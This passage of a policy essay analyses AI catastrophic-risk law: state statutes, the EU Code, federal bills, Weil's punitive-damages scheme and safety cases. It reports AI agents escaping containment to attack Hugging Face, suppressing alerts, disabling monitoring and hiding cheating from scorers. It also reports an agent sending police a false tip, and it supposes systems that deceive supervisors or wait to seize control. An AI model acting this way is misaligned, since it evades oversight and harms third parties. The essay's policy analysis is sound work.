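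Like the American policy on pathogens, this approach allows a decision without knowing the chance of a catastrophe. But the company chooses the tier, and two careful companies could choose very different ones. The Commission can challenge their choices, and since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of 30 billion dollars could be fined up to 900 million dollars, far more than under California's law.

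| | What brings the main duties into play | Time to report an incident | Must the developer hold back a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 10²⁶ calculations and 500 million dollars in revenue | 15 days | Only if its own framework says so |
| New York | The same | 72 hours | Only if its own framework says so |
| Illinois | The same | 72 hours | Only if its own framework says so |
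| EU | A model with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Yes under the Code, if the risk fails the developer's own criteria |

### Which duties the Hugging Face attack triggered

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had to report the attack under SB 53 only if it fell within the law's list of critical safety incidents.

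| Reportable incident under SB 53 | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm | Nothing close to 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | OpenAI lost control, but no known injury |
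| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only deception that the developer designed the test to bring out. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED reported that OpenAI did not have to tell the state because the law excludes the kind of evaluation it was running, but that description of the exclusion is too broad.

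It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI at all. They escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the service that fetched software for them, which is not obviously deception. A prosecutor could argue that hiding cheating from a scoring program is deception. OpenAI later reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, which is closer to what the legislators had in mind.

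Other duties applied whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI had to follow its published framework, avoid misleading statements about it and assess the risks of using its models internally. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI never set up the monitoring it had promised. If that is true, the attack exposed a violation of SB 53, even if OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

The European Code would probably have required a report within five days, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, caused by a signatory's model, even if no one is injured. But the attack took place about three weeks before the Commission could impose fines. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

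Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong and that he had worked hard to produce a bill the governor would sign. But the attack reveals a gap in SB 53, which usually doesn't require a developer to disclose a near miss. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap because their drafters copied SB 53's list of incidents.

### The main bill in Congress

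The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would close this gap. It defines catastrophic risk almost as SB 53 does, but it would treat any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one was injured. Developers would have to report each incident within 72 hours to the Commerce Department, which could collect the sort of record that insurers and courts now lack. The bill does not define "loss of control", so a company with a history like OpenAI's might have to report dozens of minor escapes a year.

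The bill also defines how much risk is acceptable, which the state laws do not. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate. Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

This resembles the Hand formula, but it can demand less. Suppose that a model will bring benefits worth 100 billion dollars and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a 10-trillion-dollar loss. The expected loss is:

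10 trillion ÷ 1,000 = 10 billion dollars.

The benefits are ten times as large, so the model passes. Suppose a $50 million precaution would halve the risk. It would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion, so a court that applied the Hand formula would call the developer careless for not taking it. But under the bill's definition, the model is acceptable without the precaution. The developer could still be liable for negligence, because the bill does not override state laws that do not target AI developers.

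The calculation also needs a probability. If the possible loss is 10 trillion dollars and the benefits are 100 billion, the model in this example passes at any probability below 1 in 100, so most of the disagreement among experts about how likely the loss is would not affect the result. But 10 trillion dollars is far too low a value for human extinction, and with a higher value the disagreement matters. The organisation that makes the judgment would face little pressure from the courts to get it right, because under the bill victims could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury.

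The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two stages. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making new findings. The developer could ask the department for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A court could normally review the order only after it became final, and would have to uphold it unless it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

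Obernolte argues that the bill focuses on the biggest developers and gives companies one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). That standard would displace the provisions on transparency, audits and incident reports in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed an earlier, 269-page draft within hours of its release in June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong essay, objects that the bill gives a new Commerce Department office a long list of tasks, from licensing auditors to reviewing incident reports, but does little to set the office up.

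A smaller flaw is that the new office could raise, but not lower, the amount of computing power that brings a model under the Act. If better methods let companies build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the Act to cover those models.

### Anthropic's draft and the meaning of "imminent"

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order, and no other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

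The FRONTIER Act would let the government act first and defend its decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require it to persuade a judge before it could act. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). If the evidence was insufficient, the developer could continue.

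The word "imminent" could matter as much as the burden of proof. Suppose a model has a 1-in-200 chance of causing a 10-trillion-dollar loss in the next five years. The expected loss is 50 billion dollars, but a judge might reasonably find that it is not imminent. A model that is already helping someone plan an attack for next week that would cause a billion dollars in damage would easily meet the test, though the possible loss is ten thousand times smaller. Requiring imminence is sensible when later warnings will leave time to act, but warnings of a loss of control may come too late, particularly if the model can hide what it is doing.

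The FRONTIER Act has some of the same problem, but it defines imminent risk more loosely, as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. If "present or impending" describes the risk, a model that is dangerous today qualifies even if the disaster may be years away. If it describes the disaster, the test is nearly as strict as Anthropic's. A court would probably have to decide which reading is right.

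Hashim collects several objections to Anthropic's draft. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the judge must consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but is not told to consider the harm of leaving it unblocked. This omission could decide a close case, but it matters less when the danger is obvious, because the judge must already have found a risk of catastrophe. Calvin also thinks the draft might make models harder to block than under existing law, because state courts and legislatures could no longer block them on grounds of catastrophic risk.

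Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" it had advocated since June (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). There is also a reasonable case for involving a judge, because an official who can halt a company's main product on a preliminary determination could use that power to punish the company for political reasons. Hashim suggests that the government's treatment of Anthropic explains the company's caution. But a judge could still provide that protection if the law let the government suspend a model for a few weeks and then required it to persuade a court, without demanding proof that a catastrophe is close. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI systems that do AI research.

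Neither text was close to becoming law that autumn. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, considered federal legislation unlikely in the near term. Anthropic's text was a discussion draft. After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a broader plan.

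## Gabriel Weil's proposal to charge for catastrophes that did not happen

The fines in the state AI laws are tiny compared with the losses a developer may risk causing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants tort law to make up the difference. When an AI system does limited harm but could easily have done far more, the developer would pay for that harm and for the catastrophe it had risked.

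### Losses that no court can collect

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters that would bankrupt the developer or leave no working court. He told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that liability policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so such a policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths.

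Weil imagines a company with a 50 percent chance of making 100 billion dollars and a 1-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The expected gain is 50 billion dollars. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at 10 million dollars, the total is 80,000 trillion dollars, and a millionth of that is 80 billion, so the expected loss to the world exceeds the expected gain. But a company with assets of 100 billion dollars can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only 100,000 dollars.

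In almost every state, relatives who sue over a death cannot recover what life was worth to the person who died. Applied literally, this rule would mean zero damages for a quick and painless human extinction, because there would be no hospital bills and no grieving relatives. Weil does not expect judges to follow the rule that far, but he would like legislatures to change it.

### Strict liability, insurance and punitive damages

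Weil would treat training and deploying unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. In a negligence case, a court would not ask whether the developer should have built the system at all, just as a court judging a car accident considers whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth making. Weil (2024) adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence law requires only well-established precautions. A developer that has to pay for every injury its system causes also has a reason to look for new precautions.

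Weil would also make insurance compulsory, with a minimum that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it at an affordable price, or had enough capital to insure itself. This would subject developers who think the danger is imaginary to a check by a more cautious decision-maker. Trout supports compulsory insurance partly because of the "winner's curse", in which the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. The minimum could not cover the worst cases, since even $10 billion of cover is about twenty times what Trout expected insurers to sell voluntarily.

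Punitive damages would deal with the harm above the insurable limit. Weil would set that limit low at first and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more cover. His main example is an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred patients each suffer 100,000 dollars of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing 1 trillion dollars:

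1 trillion × 0.002 = 2 billion dollars.

Each patient would therefore receive 20 million dollars in punitive damages in addition to the 100,000 dollars. Weil has suggested that some of the punitive damages could go to someone other than the plaintiffs, since their purpose is to deter.

### What one incident would have to cost

The example leaves out the chance that the smaller incident never happens. If only 1 in 100 such systems fails in this visible way, a $2 billion award would cost developers an average of only $20 million per system. For the award to match the risk, the court must divide the expected harm from the catastrophe by the probability of the smaller incident.

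Suppose that an incident of some kind happens in 1 of 100 deployments, and an uninsurable loss of 1 trillion dollars in 1 of 1,000,000. The expected catastrophe costs 1 million dollars per deployment. Since only one deployment in a hundred leads to a lawsuit, each incident must carry a hundred times as much:

1 million ÷ 0.01 = 100 million dollars.

The table shows what happens if the chance of catastrophe is a thousand times lower or higher, assuming each incident also does $10 million of ordinary harm.

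| Chance of the trillion-dollar loss | Expected loss per deployment | Extra damages per incident | Compared with ordinary damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $1,000 | $100,000 | 1 percent |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million | $100 million | 10 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $100 billion | 10,000 times |

The lowest award might not cover the lawyers' fees, and the highest is about five times the most insurance Trout thinks any company can buy. Informed people hold views across this range and beyond it. The chance of an incident is easier to estimate because developers can count past incidents, as OpenAI did when it reported more than 80 losses of control in testing.

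For extinction, even the middle row produces an award that nobody could pay. If extinction is valued at 80,000 trillion dollars, a 1-in-a-million risk of it has an expected cost of 80 billion, and the award for each incident would have to be 8 trillion. The scheme would still deter developers. A developer with assets of 100 billion dollars and a 1-in-100 chance of losing them all expects to lose 1 billion, which is 10,000 times its expected loss under ordinary liability.

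Weil's own formula appears in his *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. It gives a plaintiff's share of the punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm for which no court could collect damages, CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is the total ordinary harm the developer should have expected. In the example, N is 1 million dollars, CP is 10 million, and CT is 10 million × 0.01, or 100,000. Ignoring the last term for now, S is 100 million, so the formula includes the correction missing from the clinical trial example. However, Weil also describes CT as the harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CT is 10 million and S is 1 million, so the developer would expect to pay 1 percent of what it should.

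### Precautions that reduce both dangers

Punitive damages for small incidents prevent catastrophes only if the cheapest way to avoid the incidents also makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the developer in the example can either retrain its model to be less deceptive, which halves both risks, or add a filter that stops nine in ten small incidents but would not stop a catastrophe.

| Precaution | Chance of an incident | Chance of catastrophe | Expected punitive damages if each award stays at $100 million | If the court recalculates |
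|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Retraining | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Filter | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | $100,000 | $1 million |

With fixed awards, the developer would choose the filter and save 900,000 dollars without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. If the court knew that incidents had become rarer and raised the award to 1 billion dollars, the filter would save the developer nothing in punitive damages.

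In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that companies might eliminate warning signs instead of dangers, and he relies on the last term of his formula to prevent this. EP is an elasticity that measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average elasticity for all the ordinary harm the system does.

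Suppose a hospital's AI system does equal amounts of harm by deceiving patients (elasticity 1) and by making mistakes in their bills (elasticity 0.2), so the average elasticity is 0.6. If N is $60 million, the deceived patients share $50 million and those with wrong bills share $10 million. This gives the developer five times as much reason to worry about a lawsuit over deception as about one over billing.

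Because the formula divides by the average elasticity, the elasticities affect how plaintiffs share the money but not the total. If every elasticity were a tenth as large, the total would still be 60 million, even though precautions against the injuries would hardly reduce the chance of catastrophe. The developer could still lower the bill by reducing N, if it could prove the reduction to a jury. It could also escape the bill without reducing N, by preventing ordinary harm altogether or by making incidents so rare that the award would exceed its assets. For a developer with 100 billion dollars and an N of 1 million, this would happen if fewer than 1 in 100,000 deployments caused an incident.

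### Limits on punitive awards

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which are much worse than ordinary carelessness. A developer that knew its agents were escaping and carried on might have to pay them, but one that took every known precaution would not. The Constitution's guarantee of due process has also made courts reluctant to allow punitive awards many times larger than the ordinary damages, and in Weil's clinical trial example they are 200 times larger.

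Weil replies that some precedents allow high multiples and that the malice requirement does not fit the purpose of deterrence. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell had argued that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability, so that if only one victim in four sues, that victim receives four times the harm. Courts have not adopted their approach. Weil's proposal goes further, because the three victims who do not sue were still injured, while he would base awards on catastrophes that never happened. He admits that there is no precedent for this.

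Weil expects more from legislatures than from judges. Judges could apply strict liability to AI alone, but if they dropped the malice requirement for punitive damages, they would change the law for every kind of accident. A statute could be limited to AI, and it would warn developers in advance, which might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. Developers would know the rule, but they still would not know whether to expect an award of $100,000 or $100 billion.

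### Juries and the probability of extinction

To estimate N, Weil would have experts test a model for particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate how likely the model is to be capable of taking it and, if it is capable, how likely it is to do so. If both chances are 1 in 1,000, the chance of that catastrophe is 1 in a million. The total for all the routes would be a minimum, since the experts might have missed some.

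Each side would bring its own experts, and the jury would choose between them. Weil thinks juries need not be accurate, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This is a reasonable answer to random error but a much weaker answer to bias. If juries consistently put a 1-in-a-billion risk at 1 in a million, nobody could detect the mistake, however many cases they decided.

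The economist Robin Hanson proposed giving juries less freedom by using a fixed formula that raises punitive damages for each danger sign on a list. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and doubts that a jury could always tell whether a sign, such as self-improvement, was present.

He also points out that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. His own rule limits that advantage, because N must reflect what a reasonable developer would have estimated before deployment. The jury can use the failure as evidence of what the developer should have known, but it may not raise the estimate simply because something went wrong.

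The comparison with other policies is only partly fair. A regulator deciding whether to require the $50 million precaution mentioned earlier against a $10 trillion loss only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 1 in 200,000. A jury has to set a dollar amount, and a tenfold change in its estimate of the risk changes the award tenfold.

### Catastrophes with no smaller precursor

Punitive damages will not deter a developer that expects no lawsuits before the catastrophe. Weil accepts that his scheme would work badly if a capable system behaved well until it could take control permanently. He thinks smaller incidents are still likely, because a system might care only about a short-term goal, or might try to seize control and fail. For the scheme to work, developers must believe that a dangerous system will probably cause at least one such incident before it causes a catastrophe.

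The incidents of 2026 support Weil on this, but many did too little damage for a lawsuit. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Anthropic research agent that tried to fill in American visa applications and sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. The applications were incomplete, and the police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic apparently found out only later, while searching old logs. If each discovery could cost 100 million dollars, developers would have a strong reason not to search their logs, so the scheme would work better alongside a duty to monitor agents and report incidents.

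Weil has suggested that compulsory insurance would protect against developers who expect few warning incidents. But an insurer that shared this expectation would anticipate few claims and could charge a low premium. Weil concedes this elsewhere, writing that developers may take too much risk if they and their insurers are confident that such incidents will not occur. California and some other states also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, so legislators there would have to change the law before premiums could reflect those damages.

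### Trout's criticism

Trout made several of these objections in 2024, including the constitutional one. He doubted that courts could find small harms that are reliably connected to catastrophic ones, and expected their estimates to be improvised and to vary widely. He argued that developers would get such an indirect and noisy signal that they might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. He proposed instead that developers pay the government a fee before training, which would not require identifying any such small harms.

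Weil prefers lawsuits to a tax based on a model's size. Such a tax, like Trout's fee, would not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. He wants a "misalignment tax" that falls on systems that turn out to be unsafe. He says that if officials could measure a model's danger before deployment, they could simply decide whether to allow the deployment. Trout's survey of experts is meant to provide this measurement.

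They also disagree about capping liability, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear power. Trout argues that a cap far above 200 billion dollars would make developers do less without making them more careful. Weil thinks doing less is sometimes the right response. If a developer thinks a model carries a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction, he wants the developer to wait six months for better safety methods. He also argues that developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves, because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

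### Bills and rival proposals in 2025 and 2026

Weil told Filan that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that state lawmakers were afraid of opposing technology companies. He hoped his idea would look moderate if politicians began to consider banning advanced models, and he wanted it ready in case they did.

Rhode Island's legislators have taken up the strict liability part of Weil's proposal. Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) and a matching Senate bill, which Weil endorsed, would have made developers liable when their AI systems injured people who were not using them. A developer could avoid liability by showing that its system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. The system in the clinical trial would fail that test, since a human recruiter may not deceive patients either. A Senate committee held its bill for further study in March 2025,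 according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). House members introduced another bill on liability for AI injuries, *H 8052* (2026), in February 2026.

Interest in AI liability grew after the attack on Hugging Face. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argued that American tort law already had a suitable category for advanced AI. In October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). These proposals mainly concern people whom AI has already harmed. Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen would be a much larger step, and Weil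 was still calling for changes that would make companies answer for catastrophic risks (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, 2026).

The Trump administration has supported liability as an alternative to new rules. But in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough, and notes that few precedents settle whether the developer or the user should pay. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Senator Hawley's call for new regulation as a break with the White House and much of his party.

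Scholars have looked for other ways to cover losses too large for one company to pay. Under "shared residual liability" (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025), AI companies would bear part of the cost of one another's catastrophes, as nuclear reactor owners do, which would give them a reason to share safety methods with competitors. This would help after a disaster somewhat larger than one developer could pay for, but no one could collect anything after human extinction. Weil has estimated that making several defendants jointly liable raises the largest harm they can pay for by less than a factor of ten.

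Strict liability also has critics who accept that AI can do serious harm. Mark Geistfeld, who is drafting principles on AI liability for the American Law Institute, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that the cost of insurance could make strict liability hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Kahn warns that strict liability could discourage companies from releasing open-source models and might push AI developers into competing with their own customers.

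## Safety cases and making the developer prove safety

Someone who sues an AI developer for negligence has to prove carelessness, and under Anthropic's draft bill the government would have to prove danger before it could block a model. In Britain, a company may run a nuclear plant or an offshore oil platform only if it persuades a regulator that the facility is safe enough. Engineers call the company's written argument a safety case. Some AI researchers want a similar rule for the most advanced models, and in September 2026 OpenAI endorsed a version of it.

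### Nuclear sites and oil platforms

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that checking platforms against detailed rules was not enough. Under regulations that followed in 1992, the operator must write a safety case, in which it identifies every hazard that could cause a major accident and explains how it controls each one. It may not run the platform until the regulator has accepted the safety case.

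Nuclear operators already worked much the same way. Each site needs a licence, and the licence conditions require safety cases for every stage from design to dismantling. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can refuse to let an operator begin the next stage.

Neither industry has to show that an accident is impossible. British law requires operators to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after the side of an underground road collapsed and killed a miner. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and the employer must prove the disproportion. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 puts the same burden on defendants in criminal trials.

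This is stricter than the Hand formula, under which a precaution only has to be worth its cost. The law does not fix a ratio for "grossly". If it means ten times, a company could refuse the earlier 50-million-dollar precaution against a 10-trillion-dollar loss only by showing that the probability was below:

50 million ÷ (10 × 10 trillion) = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million.

The ordinary break-even point is 1 in 200,000, but inspectors usually start by comparing a plant with established good practice. They weigh costs and probabilities when that comparison doesn't settle the question. AI developers have far less good practice to point to.

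A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had recently helped prepare a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases".

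### What an AI safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the usual definition of a *safety case*, which requires the developer to offer "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a particular use in a particular setting. According to the paper, safety cases spread from heavy industry to healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine learning.

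*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that a safety case has to be about the outcome. The developer has to explain why its tests are enough to show that the system is safe, not just show that it followed a rulebook or ran the best tests available. The Illinois audits are less demanding because they only check compliance.

The simplest argument is that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm. In outline, such a case for hacking might look like this:

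| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In its planned use, the model does not make serious cyberattacks unacceptably more likely |
| Argument | The model could do so in a few main ways, each of which requires certain skills, and the model lacks those skills |
| Evidence | The model fails tests of those skills, even with good tools and plenty of time |
| Known doubts | The list of ways may be incomplete, the tests may be unlike real attacks, and the testers may not have got the best out of the model |

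As with the collider reviews, small doubts add up quickly. If a safety case depends on ten claims and each has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 90 percent.

An argument from inability also stops being valid as models become more capable. OpenAI could hardly have made one about its agents after they broke into Hugging Face. A safety case for testing them again would have to show that the test environment could contain them.

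On 28 September 2026, during the six-day halt in training, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

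That is a real concession about who should have to produce evidence. But unless a regulator reads the documents, OpenAI both makes the argument and decides whether it is good enough, which an oil company cannot do with its own safety case.

### Limits, thresholds and promises to stop

A regulator could instead set a maximum probability of disaster. Britain's Health and Safety Executive published such limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The Executive regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for the public. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

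Because human extinction would kill everybody, a yearly extinction risk of more than 1 in 10,000 would by itself exceed the limit on risk to the public. Nobody can show whether AI meets that limit, so whoever has the burden of proof loses.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because developers can evaluate a model's capabilities more easily than the risk it creates. They would still use limits on risk to help choose the thresholds. Suppose society will tolerate a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of some disaster, and experts guess that a model able to break into hospital networks unaided would raise the chance to 1 in 100,000. The developer could then treat that ability as the threshold, and would need safeguards that cut the risk at least tenfold before going further.

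The experts' guess is as poorly founded as before, but it has the advantage that they make it before anyone knows which company's product will be affected, and the later decision depends on a test result. OpenAI was applying such a threshold in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's own framework. Under the framework's 2025 version, OpenAI must halt further development when a model reaches that level, until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

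*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that capability thresholds govern what developers must do as models improve, but mostly don't cover who may later obtain a dangerous ability. The thresholds also don't account for how likely a model is to misuse its abilities, which can differ greatly between models with the same abilities.

A third approach is a promise to stop if specified evidence appears. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had chosen. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a 2023 scheme in which other developers would also pause related work when one company found a dangerous capability. It cites a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", though the word "sufficiently" probably accounts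 for some of the agreement.

The value of a developer's promise to stop depends on how well it describes the evidence that would trigger it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether that condition has been met. A promise to stop if a model copies itself to an outside computer would be much easier to enforce, though it would also give the developer a reason not to look for such copying.

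| Trigger | Who has to show what | When nobody can give a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The developer, that the system is safe enough | The developer may use other evidence, but cannot proceed if the argument is unconvincing |
| Numerical limit | Depends on the law | The limit cannot be applied, so the party with the burden of proof loses |
| Capability threshold | A tester, that the model has or lacks an ability | The test result decides |
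| Promise to stop | Someone, that the specified evidence has appeared | Work continues until it does |

### The case against using extinction estimates

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the strongest criticism of probabilities in this debate. It goes through the possible bases for an estimate, much as Knight did. Extinction by AI has no set of similar cases to count, and no theory comparable to the physics that helps astronomers estimate the chance of a giant asteroid impact. That leaves personal judgment, and informed people's judgments differ enormously.

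Their main evidence is a forecasting tournament in late 2022, whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, was 0.38 percent. Spread evenly over the remaining 78 years, these figures come to about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 per year. The British limit for the public is 1 in 10,000 per year, so AI would be intolerable by the experts' estimate and possibly tolerable by the superforecasters'.

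Past accuracy does not help much in choosing between the groups. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, the number of forecasts needed to show which is better is roughly:

1 ÷ 0.01⁴ = 100 million.

Someone who gave a 1 percent chance to a disaster with a true chance of one in a million could therefore have an excellent forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. The same scoring rule also sets an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so a cautious forecaster errs toward higher estimates.

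Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on political grounds, that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of evidence is on those who want restrictions. They set aside the possibility that the risk estimates are too low, and want policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Repairing software is an example. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This work would be useful even if no AI system ever escaped again.

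One reader replied that uncertainty also applies to arguments against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but that estimate has no track record behind it either. The reader thought that policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high. Better software security would do some good against many cyberattacks, but it may not be enough against a system that people cannot regain control of.

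Another reader noticed that the probability of an AI disaster depends on what people do about it, unlike the probability of an asteroid impact. An estimate that assumes good precautions cannot show that the precautions are unnecessary. Amodei similarly objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because he thinks careful developers can make the risk very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies that Amodei mostly asserts this (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

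I find the criticism of the numbers convincing. It is a serious problem for schemes that turn a probability into a sum of money, such as Trout's fee or Weil's punitive damages. It is a much weaker objection to safety cases and capability thresholds, which can rely on what a model has done in tests. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote two years before the escapes of 2026, when they thought there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind. The escapes are evidence about the early steps towards a loss of control, but they do not make the extinction estimates more reliable.

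The political argument is harder to settle. The people exposed to a risk have freedoms too, and they could reasonably reject a developer's belief that its system is safe. British law already makes oil companies justify the safety of their platforms to a regulator, but Parliament acted after fires had killed people, and engineers understood the effects of burning gas.

### Acting too early or too late

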